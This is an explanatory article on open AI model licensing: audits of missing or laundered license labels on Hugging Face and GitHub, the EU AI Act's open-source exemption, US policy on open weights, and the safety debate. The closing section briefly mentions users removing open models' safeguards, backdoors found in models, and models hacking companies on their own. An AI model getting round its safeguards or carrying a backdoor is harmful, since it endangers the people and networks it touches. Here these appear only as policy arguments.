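The study started with 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and kept those that could be linked to a training dataset and either had at least one "like" or were the base for a model that did. It then searched GitHub for Python programs with at least one star that load these models. This produced 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model and an application. In 28,724 of the chains, all three items had permissive labels. A scanner checked the license and README files of those items for at least 90% of the license text and for any copyright notice.

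| Items with permissive labels | Number | License text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better, with both documents present for seven of 462 items from 15 prominent publishers. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the design of GitHub and Hugging Face explains much of the gap. GitHub encourages developers to add a license file, while Hugging Face lets them name a license in the settings at the top of a README.

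Most of this looks like missing paperwork rather than the deceit that "washing" suggests. A publisher who owns a model and tags it "Apache 2.0" has made its intention fairly clear, and the full license text is easy to find. The researchers, who note that they aren't lawyers, warn that ordinary copyright may apply to reuse without the documents. That could happen, but a publisher would have trouble suing someone for relying on the publisher's own label.

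The audit also checked whether copyright notices were passed down the chain. Where a model had both documents, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. This figure doesn't measure infringement, because the duty to include the notice applies to copies of the model, and an application's author may never distribute one. The researchers found applications by searching for code that loads a model by name, and such code often downloads the weights when it runs. The matching method would also miss a reworded notice.

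### Where the obligations disappear

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the second audit, followed the labels themselves through 232,270 chains covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. The researchers sorted licenses into seven categories, including permissive, copyleft, share-alike, machine-learning-specific and unknown. They counted two kinds of what they call license laundering. In one, an item with no declared license leads to a later item with a definite one. In the other, a later item drops a license category that an earlier one had.

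They found that 62.3% of the chains include at least one item with no declared license. A few datasets cause most of this. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labeled photographs, has no declared license, but 208 of the 243 models linked to it do, and those models are linked to 1,709 applications. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model follows an unlicensed dataset. The study counts a popular dataset thousands of times, once for each chain it appears in, so 62.3% isn't the share of models or datasets without a license. For those shares, they cite a 2025 study by Stalnaker and colleagues, which found no recognizable license tag on 65.0% of Hugging Face models and 74.7% of datasets.

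Of the 87,639 chains where every item had a known license, 37.5% lost a license category along the way. Permissive labels lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Every category with stronger obligations lasted less than 7% of the time, and share-alike terms, which require adaptations to carry the same license, lasted 4.7% of the time.

Copyleft labels were dropped most often between dataset and model, and machine-learning licenses between model and application. Models kept a dataset's copyleft label only 0.9% of the time, while applications kept a model's copyleft label 39.0% of the time. For machine-learning licenses, the rates were 55.8% and 4.2%. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a machine-learning license, but of the 321 applications that use it and declare a license, 314 don't declare a machine-learning license. People who look only at the application will therefore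 usually not see the use restrictions that RAIL's drafters wanted passed on.

A restriction that is missing from a project's license label hasn't necessarily been violated. An MIT label on a GitHub project normally describes the project's own code. If the project tells users to download StarCoder, StarCoder keeps its own license regardless of that label. Similarly, the terms of a share-alike license may not apply to a model trained on the licensed text unless the weights contain a copy or adaptation of that text. Courts haven't settled whether they do. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they tracked labels, not legal status. They also counted vague tags such as "other" as unknown, although some of these may stand for deliberate custom licenses.

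A larger limit of both audits is that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets, and the researchers studied popular ones. Nobody knows whether the rest have better or worse labels.

A third study from the same university, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the license fields were empty. Among the license sequences it could trace from parent models to the models derived from them, 34.8% of the distinct patterns were incompatible. In the most common conflict, the parent's license prohibited commercial use but the child's label allowed it. This is more serious than a missing notice because a fine-tuned model usually contains most of its parent's weights.

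### If the Apache label is wrong

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Devstral 2 and uploads the result with an Apache 2.0 tag, and a company with $30 million in monthly revenue uses it in a product. The hobbyist can license only their own changes. Mistral's revenue cap covers derivatives "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party", so the company, which is over the cap, has no permission from Mistral. If copyright protects the weights, the company is infringing, and trusting the tag is generally no defence.

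The company probably couldn't recover its losses from the hobbyist either. Apache 2.0 provides the work "as is", with no promise that it doesn't infringe someone's rights. Its patent license covers only patents that the contributors can license, so the hobbyist's tag gives the company no rights to any patents Mistral holds. The company would have to buy a license, replace the model or risk a lawsuit.

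The legal risk is much smaller when the tag is right about the model but leaves out its training data. The researchers' main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model with an Apache 2.0 tag that 1,656 GitHub applications use. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no declared license and three have share-alike terms. But the model converts sentences into lists of numbers for search rather than writing text, so it can't reproduce passages from those datasets. Someone who only runs the model therefore faces little risk of claims from the datasets' owners. A developer who downloads the datasets to train a new model is copying them directly and needs either permission or an exception such as fair use.

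A false license label on a dataset can therefore cause more trouble than one on a model. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT label. Nobody who copied it could rely on that license, because the authors and publishers had never given the person who applied it the right to license their books. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

Missing notices occasionally have legal consequences too. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a Milan court held that a company that broke the conditions of a BSD license had lost the license retroactively, so its commercial distribution was infringement. A company that ships a model inside a product should therefore include the full license and any notices it can find, even if the publisher left them out.

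Before relying on a license tag, a user can follow the "base model" links on Hugging Face back to the original developer, read the license there, and save a dated copy in case the page changes. The researchers know of no tool that traces licenses across both Hugging Face and GitHub. Ajibode and colleagues built software that predicts missing licenses from a model's configuration file and tags, which could help a company find models that need a closer look. But a predicted license doesn't grant permission, so a user who finds the license field empty still has to ask the copyright holder.

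## What legal advantages does the open-source label bring?

In the EU, the developer of an open-source model can skip some paperwork, unless the model is among the most powerful. In the US, federal officials have left open models out of their voluntary safety reviews. Neither government uses OSI's definition of open source. A company can qualify for the European exemption without publishing its training code. From what is publicly known, it can qualify for the American one just by releasing the weights.

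### What the EU's AI Act waives

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and puts most of the duties on the "provider", usually the organization that developed the model. The provider can be anywhere in the world. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, uploading a model to a public site where Europeans can download it counts as placing it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of the main duties. A provider must:

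- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and show it to regulators on request
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from data mining
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Under Article 54, those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there, which helps organizations such as Ai2 in the US.

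The EU AI Act still requires a copyright policy and a training summary for open-source models, because an open license doesn't necessarily reveal what a model was trained on or how its developer complied with copyright law (Recital 104).

Models with "systemic risk" get no exemption. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the recital, such a model may be transparent, but that isn't enough to excuse its provider. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

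Some fully open models are already close to the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The larger Apertus 1.5 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 70% of the threshold. Its Swiss developers could still use the exemption, but not for a model twice as large trained on the same amount of data.

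The exemption is therefore most useful to small and medium-sized developers, especially those outside the EU. Even they may not save much work, since a careful developer would write much of the documentation anyway. The Act also excludes many open-source AI systems (finished products rather than models), but inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls this exclusion largely formal because the copyright and training-summary duties remain.

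People who fine-tune an open model rarely take on these duties. The Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if they change it significantly, and suggests a rough threshold of more than a third as much computing as the original took. Even then, they only have to document their own changes.

### What changed in 2026

The exemption didn't change when the EU amended the AI Act. On June 29, the Council of the EU approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Commission's online text of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus altered, and nothing in Article 53 is marked.

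On August 2, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The Commission's AI Office does this work, and its evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests to providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

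### The Commission's test and OSI's

The Act describes a free and open-source license in a single sentence, so most of the detail comes from the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

| | AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Open Source AI Definition |
|---|---|---|
| License terms | Anyone may use, change and share the model; narrow safety restrictions are acceptable | Anyone may use, change and share the system for any purpose |
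| Weights | Public | Available on OSI-approved terms |
| Architecture | Public information about it | Included in the code |
| Training code | Not required | Required, under an OSI-approved license |
| Training data | Only the public summary that every provider owes | A description that would let a skilled person build a similar system |
| Payment | No charge for access or commercial use; optional support may cost money | No separate rule |
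| Very large models | No exemption | Same test as for any other model |

The Commission says a license doesn't qualify if it limits a model to research, sets a threshold for the number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses. It also rules out indirect ways of monetizing access, such as showing ads on the only site that offers the model or collecting users' personal data, unless the provider needs the data purely for security.

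The Commission is more lenient than OSI about safety restrictions. It accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions don't unfairly single out particular users. BLOOM fails OSI's definition, the OSAID, because its license restricts use, but it might pass the Commission's test. Apertus might pass too, though its acceptable-use policy could be a problem under the OSAID.

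Olmo 3 should pass both tests because Ai2 publishes its weights, code and data, and the model is far too small to fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Llama 4 should fail both because its license has a 700-million-user threshold.

Mistral Large 3's Apache license and public weights should meet the Commission's test, so Mistral could claim the exemption if the model doesn't count as a systemic risk. But the model fails the OSAID because Mistral hasn't described the training data. Mistral's license for Large 4 would probably fail the Commission's test too, since companies that sell access to models need a separate commercial license. Mistral evidently thought it could earn more from that restriction than it would save on paperwork, or expected Large 4 to count as a systemic risk and so not qualify for the exemption.

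Conversely, a model whose developer published all its data and code would meet the OSAID regardless of size, but it would get no exemption if it were above the Act's threshold.

The weakness of the EU's rule is its assumption that open models are already transparent. A start-up that builds a product on a closed model has a right to documentation of what the model can do and where it fails. If it uses an exempt open-weight model instead, it can examine the weights and read the public information on usage, but it may learn less about how the developer trained and tested the model. As inno3 points out, the Act's minimal definition doesn't guarantee access to the data or a practical way to reproduce the model.

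Jordan Maris, policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, argues that developers who build on a model need information about its data to check for bias, copyright problems and data poisoning. Adopting the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) as the legal test would give them that information, but it would also exclude most of today's popular models. The developers of those models might then write documentation for regulators and still tell the public nothing about the data.

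A third definition could influence future laws. In May 2026, digital ministers from the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness, to which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) contributed. *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion thread from the open-source law conference EOLE, reports that under this vocabulary the developer of an open-source model may withhold training data only if sharing it is legally or technically impossible, and must then provide information about what is missing. In 2025, OSI summarized the OSAID's data rule in much the same way, although the definition itself requires only a description of the data.

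### Who can act against a false claim?

Even where the law offers no advantage for it, calling a model open source helps companies attract developers and reassure buyers. OSI has little power to stop companies from misusing the term. It can criticize them, but it can't sue for trademark infringement because it holds no trademark on "open source".

The AI Office can act on a claim that a model is open source only when the claim affects a legal duty. If a company releases a model under a license with a revenue cap, calls it open source and prepares no documentation, it breaks the Act, because the revenue cap disqualifies the model from the documentation exemption. If the company does prepare the documentation, it can still call the model open source in its advertising without breaking Article 53.

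Customers who ask for documentation and don't get any are the most likely to notice a false claim to the exemption. They can now complain to the AI Office through a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (roughly, "EU AI regulation enters the real enforcement stage"), describes two more channels, one for whistleblowers and one for any person or organization that suspects a violation. OSI could use the second, but the AI Office would apply the Commission's test, not OSI's.

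Advertising law covers false claims that a product is open source. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive marketing, and competitors can sue over false advertising. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that the database company Neo4j had won against competitors. The competitors had removed a restriction from the license on Neo4j's software without the right to do so, then advertised their version as free and open source.

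A similar lawsuit over an AI model would be harder to win. "Open source" has a well-established meaning for software, but a company accused of open-washing could point out that many people use the term for any model with downloadable weights. The plaintiff would have to show that customers expected more than downloadable weights and that the difference mattered to them.

### How US policy treats open models

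The US government has supported open weights for several years. In 2024, the Commerce Department advised against restricting widely available model weights, and the industry group AI Alliance welcomed that conclusion. In June 2026, an executive order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

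The White House's unpublished AI framework excludes open models, according to people briefed on it who are cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The government gets up to 30 days to review such a model before release, during which the developer has to limit its own employees' access. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

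Reports of the framework mention no test for licenses, training code or data. It is also unclear how officials would tell an open model from a closed one before release, when neither has public weights. A company could announce an open release, skip the review and then decide not to publish the weights. Since the reviews are voluntary, the main benefit of the exclusion is probably that a company can avoid a delay without upsetting the government.

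The exclusion may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the briefing they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act advanced in Congress on September 1. It would promote American open models and publicize the risks of models from foreign adversaries, according to both Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a critical commentary from a Chinese state newspaper, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill therefore favors models for being American as well as for being open. Apertus's developers publish far more than those of most American models do, but the model would presumably gain nothing because it is Swiss.

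### Reliance on Chinese models

Much of the American interest in open models comes from worry about China. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese models went from under 2% of token use in late 2024 to more than 50% by June 2026, according to Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open-weight AI*. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most companies do, so the figure probably overstates Chinese models' share of the market. But Chinese models can be much cheaper. Forkast lists a price of $0.28 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $50 for Claude Fable 5.

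The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived efforts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials had already considered several methods, including an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. They had also considered using the Entity List, which would in effect have cut off US access without a government license, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

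An open-source license would be no defence against such a ban. The MIT license gives the copyright holder's permission to use a model, but a government can still forbid its use.

Lawfare opposes a ban because Chinese models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware and have proved useful in cybersecurity. It also notes reports that the Chinese government may restrict the export of new open-weight models. If that happened, American companies could keep using the copies they had but would stop getting better versions. This risk is a stronger reason to develop American alternatives than to ban Chinese models, since a ban would cut off the supply immediately.

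Several groups want the government to support American open models more actively. On September 15, the Open Source Initiative joined the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group based at Carnegie Mellon, in calling for more of these models and for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" across industry, universities and government (Open Source Initiative, *We Must Open the Frontier*, 2026). In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbor for open weights. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

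OSI's position is a little awkward because it has spent two years telling people that open weights aren't open source, yet its joint statement presents the benefits of both together and contrasts them with closed models. The alliance makes sense when the alternative is a ban on downloadable models, but it gives legislators less reason to reserve benefits for developers who also publish their code and describe their data.

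### Should openness earn an exemption?

The main argument against special treatment is that a developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. If a closed model helps people break into computer networks, its developer can block the requests or shut the model down. The EU can order the developer of an open model to withdraw it, and download sites might remove their copies, but copies would remain on other people's machines. Users can also remove the model's safeguards fairly easily. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* warns that this could become a serious risk once open-weight models can hack companies on their own.

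Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, doesn't want to ban open weights. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he wants mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) similarly suggests requiring all models to pass tests for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons before they enter the US market.

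The fullest reply is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from July whose signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Mozilla. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models can also fail or be stolen, in ways outsiders can't detect. If the weights are public, many independent researchers can look for flaws and develop safeguards, and people who defend computer networks can use models as capable as the attackers'.

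Both sides have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to prohibit whatever makes open models good. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, but they signed the letter a few days after it came out.

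Outside inspection works best against flaws that users want fixed. If researchers find a backdoor in an open model, a bank that runs the model will want to replace it, but someone who uses the model to write malware won't install a safer version. The comparison with open-source software, which the letter relies on, is therefore weaker for deliberate misuse than for accidental flaws.

Outside inspection is also compatible with testing before release. A government could test a powerful model first and let the developer publish the weights if it passed. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open-weight systems aren't inherently less secure, and warns that rules penalizing them would favor closed ones. Even so, the same test might be harder for open models to pass. A closed model's developer can rely on filters that run on its own servers,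 whereas an open model would have to be safe enough even after someone removed its safeguards. This higher standard may be fair, because the extra risk is real, but it could keep some useful models off the market.

The EU exempts smaller open models from documentation requirements but gives the most powerful ones no special treatment. The US framework, by contrast, is meant only for the most powerful models and exempts those that are open. If the main concern is that nobody can recall a dangerous open model after its release, the EU's arrangement makes more sense, because unnecessary documentation is a small burden, while a mistaken release may be permanent. The best argument for the US exemption is that reviewing American open models wouldn't stop Chinese companies from releasing theirs.
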